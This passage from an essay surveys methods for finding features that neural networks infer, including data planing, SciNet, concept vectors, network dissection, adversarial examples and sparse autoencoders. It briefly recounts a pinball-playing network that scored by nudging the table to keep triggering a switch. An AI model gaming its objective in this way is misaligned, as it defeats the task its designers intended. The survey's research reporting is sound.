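|---|---|---|---|
| Signal events | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Background events | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Weight of each signal event | 1/100 | 1/800 | 1/100 |
| Weight of each background event | 1/500 | 1/300 | 1/200 |
| Total weight of signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight of background | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before planing, a classifier given only the bin could rank the middle bin first, the high bin second and the low bin last, for an AUC of 0.765. After planing, signal and background have equal weight in every bin, and the same classifier has an AUC of 0.5. A network could still calculate the mass, but doing so would not improve its classification. Within a bin, all signal events have the same weight and so do all background events, so planing preserves any differences between signal and background events of the same mass.

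Chang and colleagues applied this to a hypothetical heavy boson that decays into an electron and a positron, against a background of electron–positron pairs produced by way of a photon. In one version, the boson couples equally to left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does. In the other, it couples only to left-handed ones, which affects the directions in which the electron and positron tend to emerge. The electron's rapidity is then usually larger in magnitude than the positron's. For particles this light, rapidity is practically the same as pseudorapidity.

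They trained linear networks, which have no hidden layer, and deep networks with three hidden layers of 50 units.

| Boson | Removed from the data | Linear network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Mass | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Left-handed | Mass | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| Left-handed | Mass and rapidity difference | 0.524 | 0.532 |

For the symmetric boson, the networks did no better than guessing once the mass was removed. For the left-handed boson, some useful information remained. The linear network could use it as well as the deep one, so it had to be close to a weighted sum of the inputs. The distributions of the planed data suggested that it was the rapidity difference, and the linear network's output was correlated with that quantity. Removing both the mass and the rapidity difference brought the scores close to 0.5. The small remainder could be physics or noise from the binning.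 Chang and colleagues did not remove the rapidity difference alone, so their results do not show how much it contributes when a network can also use the mass.

Planing can only test quantities that someone thinks of removing. Here, the physicists had defined the boson themselves and knew from theory that mass and rapidity would matter. Chang and colleagues suggest working through a large set of candidate quantities, but removing several at once soon becomes impractical, since three quantities with 20 bins each require 8,000 bins.

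Planing also does not directly show what the original network used, because every planed score comes from a new network trained on altered data. The fall in performance shows that the useful information in the data was tied to mass. Concluding that the original network used mass requires Chang and colleagues' assumption that a deep enough network with enough training uses all the information available. Even then, the network might have used a different quantity related to mass. For example, if every pair flew apart back to back with equal momenta at right angles to the beam, the mass would always be twice the transverse momentum, so planing one would plane the other.

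This slightly weakens Boge's use of the study. Planing shows what networks in general can gain from the data, but applying the result to a particular network requires further evidence.

The same property makes planing useful when physicists want a classifier that ignores mass, as they sometimes do so that its selections don't create an artificial peak. In *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019), planing away the mass of jets reduced a network's AUC to 0.778, almost 11% below its AUC when trained on ordinary data. Physicists don't need to know here whether the network trained on ordinary data used mass or a proxy, as long as the one trained on planed data can use neither.

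### Reading a quantity out of the activations

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network designed to be easier to examine after training. An encoder compresses observations into a few hidden units, and a decoder uses those units to answer questions about the physical system. All the information the decoder gets from the observations is therefore contained in a few activations, which researchers can plot against known quantities.

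In the best-known example from Iten and colleagues, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Its middle layer had two units. Plotting their activations against the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun showed that each activation was a weighted sum of these two angles, although the network had not been given any angles measured from the Sun. In other examples, SciNet stored the frequency and damping of a pendulum in separate units and left a third unit unused, and it used the total angular momentum to predict the motion of colliding particles.

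The solar system result depends a good deal on what the researchers built in. They allowed the network to update its two activations only by adding a constant at each step. They also simulated circular orbits, in which Earth advances around the Sun by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. As seen from Earth, Mars speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards, so adding a constant to that angle would not work. The restriction is reasonable, because physicists like variables that change in simple ways, but Copernicus did not know in advance that two such variables would be enough. The network came to use angles measured from the Sun because these change at a constant rate and its design favored such variables.

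Iten and colleagues recognised the angles by comparing the activations with a quantity they already had in mind. They acknowledge that in more complex cases the network might find an entirely new representation that would be hard to learn anything from. Without a hypothesis, one can still learn how many numbers are needed, but not what they represent. In an experiment on quantum systems, the prediction error dropped once there were two hidden units for one quantum bit and six for two, which matches the number of parameters in the textbook description. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) extends SciNet to find the governing equations together with the variables, again for physics that is already known, such as Newtonian gravity.

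Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, replaces the plot with an automatic search for a formula. A network may store a quantity in distorted form. For example, a unit that tracks the area of a pane might hold the area, its square or its logarithm. Wetzel therefore compares gradients after scaling them all to the same length. For a 2-by-6-foot pane, the area has gradient (6, 2) and the square of the area has gradient (144, 48). Both point in the same direction, while the gradient of the perimeter, (2, 2), points in another. The search looks for a formula whose gradient is parallel to the unit's at every data point.

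The method recovered the exact formula that separated the classes in four of six experiments, and a very good approximation in the other two. Searching for a formula directly in the labelled data worked in only three of the six. The network helps because it provides a gradient at every data point, with most of the noise smoothed away. A companion paper, *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024), applies the method to hidden units and recovers known quantities, such as those a physical system conserves.

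The glazier's network shows how a correct formula for a unit can still mislead people about what the network uses. Unit A holds the square of the sum of width and height, so its gradient always points in the same direction as the perimeter's. Wetzel's method would correctly identify the perimeter as the quantity unit A encodes. The price depends on unit A too, so removing the unit would ruin the predictions. But the network prices by area, not perimeter, because unit B cancels everything except the area. The diagonal is a simpler case, because the network encodes it without using it.

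When a hidden unit matches a physical quantity in an ordinary network with hundreds of units per layer, the network's answers may not depend on that unit. This is less of a problem for SciNet than for most networks. If SciNet predicts well with a single hidden unit in its middle layer, its answers must depend on that unit.

### Changing a quantity inside the network

One can close that gap by finding a quantity in the activations and then interfering with it. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) did this with ShellFlow, a network that generates artificial collision events. ShellFlow was trained on about 825 million real events from the Large Hadron Collider, with no labels showing which muons came from a Z boson. Even so, the muon pairs it generates have a peak in invariant mass near 91 GeV. Part of the training penalised errors in the masses of groups of particles,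 so the idea of invariant mass did not come entirely from the data, but nothing in the training singled out the Z.

The researchers first tried to find the Z boson in the network's activations. They took the average difference between the activations for muon pairs near the Z mass and those for other pairs, and also trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Both methods yielded a direction in activation space, but adding or removing these directions changed the generated masses in ways that made no physical sense. A match between a direction and a physical quantity is therefore not enough to show that the network uses that quantity.

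They then used gradients to look for a direction that strongly affects the mass of pairs near the Z peak but barely affects other pairs. Adding moderate amounts of this direction to the muons' activations moved the peak to values between about 80 and 105 GeV, while the rest of the mass distribution stayed mostly the same. The muons' transverse momenta also shifted to around half the new mass, as the physics of the decay requires. Adding random directions of the same length left the peak between 89 and 92 GeV.

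The removal test replaced each event's component along the Z direction with the average over all muon pairs. This broadened the peak by about 18%, compared with 1–4% for random directions, and changed masses below 60 GeV by less than the sampling noise. Unlike data planing, this tests the trained network itself. The peak remained, so most of what the network has learned about the Z must lie outside this direction.

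### Quantities that physicists had overlooked

As in Boge's examples, the researchers knew the answer beforehand in all of these benchmarks, so it is still unknown how well their methods would do on a quantity that nobody had thought of.

*Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2020) comes closest to such a case. Its network classifies 32-by-32-cell images of jets by whether the jet came from a W boson or from a single quark or gluon. Physicists had six established high-level quantities for this task. A classifier that combined all six scored an AUC of 0.9504, against 0.9531 for the image network. The gap is small but well outside the statistical error, so the network was apparently using information that the six quantities did not capture.

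Faucett and colleagues compared the classifiers' decisions as well as their scores. They took a random W jet and a random background jet and checked whether two classifiers ranked them in the same order, correct or not. The proportion of such pairs on which the classifiers agree is their *average decision ordering*. It was 0.971 for the image network and the classifier using the six quantities.

They then collected the pairs on which the two disagreed and searched 7,545 candidate quantities for the one that agreed most often with the image network on those pairs. Focusing on disagreements with the network works better than focusing on wrong answers, because some jets are so ambiguous that even an ideal classifier would rank them wrongly, and a search guided by the true labels gets stuck on them.

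The winning candidate was

Σ *z*ₐ² *z*ᵦ² *z*ᵧ² *z*ᵨ² √(θₐᵦ θᵦᵧ θₐᵧ θₐᵨ)

where the sum runs over every choice of four cells, each *z* is a cell's share of the jet's transverse momentum, and each θ is the angular distance between two cells. The squares give extra weight to energetic particles. The term for any four cells is zero if two cells joined by a θ coincide, so the quantity is only non-zero for jets that have energy in at least three different places. With this as a seventh input, the combined classifier scored 0.9528, which closes the gap to within the error.

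Adding the seventh quantity made the classifier as accurate as the image network, but did not make its decisions noticeably more similar to the network's. The two still agreed on 97.1% of pairs, and even a classifier with 488 inputs agreed with the network on only 97.8%. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance differences in training. But many other candidates for the seventh quantity did about as well as the chosen one on the disputed pairs, so the formula is better evidence about the kind of information the six quantities lacked than about what the network calculates.

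This search was also limited, because physicists had defined all 7,545 candidates beforehand. Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate that step and doubt that one would want to, because the choice of candidates gives the result its physical meaning. Still, the seventh quantity was new to research on jets, so it leaves more to explain than the earlier examples do. Conservation of energy and momentum explains why invariant mass separates Z bosons from background. Faucett and colleagues could see from their formula that energetic particles and small angles carry some of the missing information, but explaining why requires a theory of how W bosons, quarks and gluons turn into jets.

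## Concepts and non-human patterns in image classifiers

Physicists have a formula for invariant mass, so they can check whether a network has inferred it. There is no formula for snow or an airplane, so researchers who study image classifiers define these candidate features by example, usually with photographs in which people have marked where each thing appears. This has worked well for some hidden units, but examples leave room for error, and people cannot supply them for properties they don't recognise. There has been evidence since 2019 that classifiers also use properties of this kind.

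### Matching hidden units to labelled pixels

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks. A hidden unit in such a network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, which produces a coarse map of where the unit is active. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used these maps to name the units. They assembled photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Most labels applied to individual pixels. The method then took four steps:

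1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the pixels labelled for each concept, and name the unit after the best match.

The score for a match is the *intersection over union*, which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 pixels as "lamp", and a unit's region covers 600 pixels, including 200 of those labelled pixels. The two regions together cover 1,000 + 600 − 200 = 1,400 pixels, so the score is 200/1,400, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04.

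In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked the automatic names with human raters, using a version of AlexNet, an early classifier, trained to recognise types of scene. Raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. They accepted the automatic name for 71% of these 194 units, or about 138, which is a little over half the layer. They accepted 91% of names that people had written. Of the 194 units, 114 responded to objects, while nearly all the describable units in the first layer responded to colours or textures.

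To test whether single units were special, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo such a rotation exactly, which leaves every output of the network unchanged. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Units therefore match concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, but the network's accuracy does not depend on this.

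### Switching units off

A unit that is active wherever there is a tree may still not affect how the network handles trees. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *GAN Dissection* (2018) on generative adversarial networks, which have a generator that turns random numbers into images and a second network that is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. Each generator had learned from photographs of one type of scene, such as churches or kitchens, without labels for the objects in them.

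In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed trees from pictures of churches by setting the activations of tree units to zero. Over 10,000 images, switching off 20 tree units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Turning on 20 door units added doors of a suitable size and style to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. Some objects were harder to remove. In pictures of conference rooms, people and curtains mostly disappeared, while tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser.

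Other units produced streaks and smudges. Finding 20 of these among 512 units took about ten minutes of looking at the images that activated each unit most. Raters preferred images generated with these 20 units off to the originals 72.4% of the time. Switching off 20 random units made no difference (49.9%).

The 2020 study also switched off units in a classifier for 365 types of scene. For "ski resort", the four most important units in the last convolutional layer responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, although the training data had no labels for objects. The results below are for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

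| Units switched off (of 512) | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Switching off the 20 units lowered accuracy over all scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the classifier needed them for ski resorts in particular.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept may have a direction in activation space but no unit of its own, as area does in the glazier's network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find such directions from user-supplied example images. To find one for stripes, a user might collect 30 pictures of striped things and some random pictures, record the activations each one produces in one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The *concept activation vector*,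 *v*, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

The next step is to find out whether moving in this direction changes an answer, such as "zebra". If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations for image *x*, and *h* for the network's zebra output as a function of those activations, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The concept's score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 80 of 100 pictures, the score is 0.8.

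In the glazier's network, the price rises by a quarter for each unit of A and falls by a quarter for each unit of B, so the gradient is (¼, −¼). The sensitivity is about 0.35 along the direction for area, (1, −1)/√2, and zero along the direction for the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The method can therefore distinguish a quantity the network uses from one it only encodes, which a plot of activations cannot do. But the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept that raises the output very slightly for every picture gets a perfect 1.

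Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, they found that stripes mattered for zebras and the colour red for fire engines. They also built a direction from pictures of "CEOs" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, so the direction seems to reflect business clothing.

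### What examples leave open

The pinstripes are an example of a general problem, which is that many concepts fit the same pictures. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's meaning from its extension, the things it applies to. People who label pictures know what the label means, but the method receives only part of its extension. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a data set in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A vector for "basketball" might then really be a vector for "orange".

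Räz raises two further objections. The first is that network dissection chooses the best name from a fixed list, which may not include the right one. This is a version of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument from a bad lot. Bau and colleagues encountered such a case in 2018, when a unit responded to white bars along the top and bottom of images and their list had no label for those shapes. The second objection draws on W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at something does not determine what a word refers to. People may see an airplane in a region where the network has only detected a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

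As a partial remedy, Räz suggests looking for the same concept with several independent methods and using synthetic images in which researchers label the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. Synthetic images can separate rival descriptions. For example, pictures of blue basketballs and actual oranges would show which concept the vector stands for, just as panes of equal area and different perimeter do for the glazier's network. No set of pictures rules out every alternative, but a description that fitted the network's behaviour on every possible picture would predict its answers correctly, which may be enough to explain a classifier.

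### Whether concepts have their own units

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but that they do not store them in single units. Part of his evidence that networks learn these concepts is that engineers can reuse much of a trained classifier for a new task, which would not work if the classifier had learned only quirks of its original data.

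His case against single units starts with the low scores in network dissection. Two 1,000-pixel regions need to share only 77 pixels to reach the threshold of 0.04, and even the best examples score only about 0.3. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

The low scores are partly due to the measure. A unit's region covers about 0.5% of positions by design, so if a fifth of all pixels were sky, a unit that responded only to sky would score about 0.025. Outlining objects is also hard, even for a program trained to do it. The segmentation program that Bau and colleagues used as their reference in 2020 averaged 0.234 on objects.

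Freiesleben's point about function is stronger. He draws on *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), in which, by his account, removing units reduced accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average. The ski resort result is more impressive, but bringing accuracy close to chance required removing 20 units, which the researchers chose for their importance to the class rather than for their match with a concept. Small groups of units clearly matter, but this does not show that a single unit contains everything the network has learned about snow.

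A feature can still be the thing to be explained despite all this. The glazier's network uses area, although neither of its units tracks area alone. Later research has moved from single neurons towards directions and the features of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found in 2025 that many common scores for matching units with concepts hardly change after massive changes to the concept labels, so a good score is not always good evidence that a unit matches a concept.

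### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, offers a way to describe what the tree units do without claiming that the network has a concept of trees. Something in a network is a *functional concept proxy*, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all of those tasks but not in some task outside the set. The tree units qualify for the task of generating pictures of churches, because switching them off removes trees from the pictures. The definition is broad, and Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person". He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody designed.

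Boge has several reasons for not calling these features "concepts". People can enrich a concept by connecting it to others, whereas a network has a fixed structure and is trained to meet one objective. A network that uses mass to classify particle collisions has no concept of particle decay. Boge also thinks some uses of concepts involve conscious imagery, and he sees little evidence that current networks are conscious.

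Boge's most specific argument is about a generator of bedroom images that produces greyish-violet smudges as well as beds. A person would not learn to connect the two. He argues that if the smudges are as meaningful to the network as the beds, then probably nothing is meaningful to it, and it has only learned which pixels tend to occur together.

This argument is not very convincing. Switching off the smudge units improved the images without changing the rest of each picture, so those units do not seem to be part of how the generator makes beds. Similarly, smudges from a dirty printer roller do not make the printed text meaningless. The argument from missing connections is better, though it may apply less to newer systems that handle images and text together. Boge expected such systems to make talk of real concepts more defensible.

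For the present question, a proxy is enough, since a network can compute or exploit a feature without having any concepts at all.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was reacting to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine-learning researchers call it a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds by using a feature that will fail outside its training and test data. Boge takes an example from Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, who examined a network that outscored human players at a pinball video game. The network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table to keep the ball triggering it, without using the flippers. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong shoves.

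In the opposite case, the *Actually Smart Hans* problem, the network succeeds because of a feature that holds up on new data and is useful for science, but people have no concept for it. Boge warned of this gap between discovery and understanding in 2022. He now adds that the network's lack of real concepts makes the gap worse, since a network with only proxies for concepts cannot explain its discovery to anyone.

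Testing a network on new data from a different source than its training data can often distinguish the two problems, which high accuracy on data from the same source cannot do. Nobody has to recognise the feature to run this test. But even if the network passes, people still have no explanation, and they may not be able to tell in advance where it will fail.

Boge again gives no confirmed case from science. His closest evidence that networks use features of this kind comes from research on adversarial examples.

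### Patterns that predict well and mean nothing to people

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In a well-known case, a classifier correctly labelled a picture of a panda, but after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with more confidence. Bau and colleagues examined what such changes do to named units. When they altered a picture of a ski resort so that the network classified it as "bedroom", activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in those for beds, sofas and people's heads. The "snow" unit must therefore respond to some faint patterns as well as to snow, so its name is correct for ordinary photographs but incomplete.

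Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these patterns are useful properties of the data, not just flaws in the network. They treat a feature as a function *f* that gives a number *f*(*x*) for each image *x*. Suppose there are two classes, with *y* = 1 for dogs and *y* = −1 for cats, and *f* averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even after an opponent makes whichever permitted change to each image lowers *y* · *f*(*x*) the most. A useful *non-robust feature* is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

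It is easy to construct a pattern that a network can use but people can't see. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a fixed, random-looking pattern covers half of the pixels. In photographs of dogs, the pixels in the pattern are on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey and the others 0.01 darker. In photographs of cats, it is the other way round. If each pixel also varies independently by about 0.2, nobody could see the pattern. But averaging over all 10,000 pixels shrinks this variation to 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, so a network that added the pixels in the pattern and subtracted the others would almost never be wrong. Changing each pixel by 0.02 against the pattern would turn every "dog" into a "cat", and the change would be very hard to see.

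To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

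| Training photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% |
| Altered towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training data is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what people can see will misclassify real dogs as cats. It can only do better than chance by learning the faint patterns, which must also be present in ordinary photographs of cats.

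The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data may learn the same non-robust features.

### Features or artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction, but asks whether they are real features or artefacts. Some might be properties of cats and dogs that humans cannot detect. Others might be by-products of how people make and process the data, like lens flare in a photograph, which can help to predict where the sun was but is not part of the landscape. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces before they can distinguish them from real features.

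The patterns may also be less unfamiliar to humans than they seem. Buckner describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label much more often than chance would predict. Boge replies that these images are a selected subset, and that people's guesses do not account for every way a small change can make a network misclassify an image.

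Later experiments cast doubt on how general non-robust features are. Ang Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), tested them with other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features were much less useful for these tasks than for classification, while robust features remained useful. Li and colleagues see non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This counts against the idea that they are basic properties of animals, which one would expect to help with many tasks. It does not show that they are unreal, because a real property can be useful for one task and not another, as the area of a pane of glass is useful for pricing it but of little use for deciding whether it will fit through a door.

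Not every adversarial example involves a useful feature. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a network but teach a new network nothing about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a cause, meaning that a network encodes more features than it has units, so their directions overlap. A small change can then affect many overlapping directions and add up to a false signal for a feature that is absent. On this view, the pattern need not correspond to anything in the world. Superposition alone would not explain why networks trained on mislabelled pictures do well on ordinary ones, although features might overlap in similar ways in networks that learn from similar data. Both kinds of adversarial example probably exist, so researchers have to find out which kind they have before they explain it.

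### Explaining a feature that has no name

Ilyas and colleagues showed that useful non-robust features exist as a group, but their relabelling experiment does not isolate a single one. So far, the thing to be explained is the general fact that photographs contain predictive patterns that people overlook. To explain a particular pattern, someone would first have to separate it from the rest, for instance as a direction in activation space or a formula over pixels. They could then ask the same three questions about it as about the glazier's area.

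In the constructed example, the answer to the first question, what the feature is, would be a list of 10,000 signs. The list describes the pattern exactly, so anyone could use it to measure the pattern, add it to a picture or remove it. Most people would still feel that they had not been told what the feature is, because the list lets them predict what the network will do but does not connect the pattern with anything else they know.

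It is easier to explain why the network came to use the feature. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves predictions, whether or not people can see it. If engineers add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data, a network relies less on non-robust features. The training procedure therefore affects which features the network uses, and researchers can establish this without having names for the features.

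The remaining question is why the pattern occurs with cats in the world, and Buckner's distinction matters most here. One could photograph the same animals with several cameras and save the files in several formats. If the pattern stopped predicting "cat", the equipment or the way people had collected the original photographs would probably explain it. If the pattern persisted, one could next examine the animals themselves, perhaps the fine texture of their fur. Either result would explain something about the feature and might give people a reason to invent a word for it.

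## Features in language models and protein models

Network dissection can only give a hidden unit a name from a list that people wrote beforehand. Since 2023, researchers have avoided this limit by using language models to describe the hidden units of other networks in ordinary sentences. They want to explain why a unit's activity is high for some words and zero for others. This comes closer than the earlier experiments to treating something a network has inferred as the thing to be explained, although a unit is not the same as the property it responds to.

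### Describing a unit and scoring the description

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Each of its hidden units has an activation for every token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe single hidden units, or neurons, in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out how the method works:

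1. Run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 and pick the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activation for each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation for each token of a test passage.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

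Suppose the test passage has five tokens and there are two rival descriptions of the neuron.

| | The | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "names of animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "the word *the*" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The actual activations average 3, so they deviate from their average by −3, 5, −2, −3 and 3. The predictions from "names of animals" average 4 and deviate by −4, 6, −4, −4 and 6. The products of the two deviations for each token sum to 80. The squared deviations sum to 56 and 120, so the correlation is 80/√(56 × 120), or about 0.98. The other description scores −0.73. But "nouns" would give the same predictions as "names of animals" and also score 0.98, so the test text has to include some nouns that are not animals to tell the two apart.

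Bills and colleagues at OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average in one layer was 0.147. They also searched that layer for directions that are easier to describe, repeatedly writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it better. These directions averaged 0.718. Since the search adjusts each direction to fit its description, the high scores show that describable directions exist but not that GPT-2 uses them.

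The research group EleutherAI later estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its procedure, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

OpenAI acknowledged that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

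### Sparse autoencoders

The scores are low partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that is active on both animals and legal citations has no short description. Polysemanticity may result from superposition. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the overlapping features from a whole layer's activations.

If *x* is the list of activations in a layer for one token, a standard sparse autoencoder calculates

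*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)  and  *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* is much longer than *x* and holds the activity of each learned feature. Each column of *D* is a direction in the original layer, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* by adding up these directions in the amounts given by *z*. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to reduce

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

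averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that most features are zero for any given token, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second solution because its penalty is smaller. If the network had computed two properties that often occur together in these proportions, the autoencoder would merge them into one feature.

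In a related error, an autoencoder splits one property across several features. Paulo and Belrose recount a case in which one feature represents words starting with L and another represents the token "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion", because activating both would incur a larger penalty in training. "Words starting with L" would then be an almost correct description of the general feature, with exceptions that would be hard to guess.

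Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text (Rabiza 2024, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*). A human rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the description scores of Bills and colleagues to such features. It also calculated the scores on randomly chosen passages, because a feature may be easy to describe only where it is most active. By 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and some hoped eventually to list every feature in a model. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have made that hope look much less realistic.

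### Repeating the training

If a network had a single correct list of features, autoencoders trained from different random starting weights should find roughly the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if both the directions that detect them and the directions that rebuild them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

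In the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 learned features were shared between training runs. In the smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. Even with nine training runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good descriptions, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

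Earlier studies had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust to the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, and Paulo and Belrose cite overlaps above 90% for GPT-2. Those studies used fewer features and an older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable. But agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose added features, though one would expect it to rise if larger autoencoders were approaching a complete list. They recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than the features the model truly uses.

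Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms of words. Several unstable features together often cover the same small region of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise, but each run divides that region differently.

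The glazier's network is a simple example of this. The area and the square of the diagonal contain the same information as the activations of units A and B, so finding the same two-dimensional space every time would not show that the network prices by area.

### Features in random networks

An interpretability method should give different results for a network that has learned something and one that has not. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, which cannot predict text. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the random copies had description scores similar to those from the trained models. The scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a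 new random code, so that the network's input no longer identified the token.

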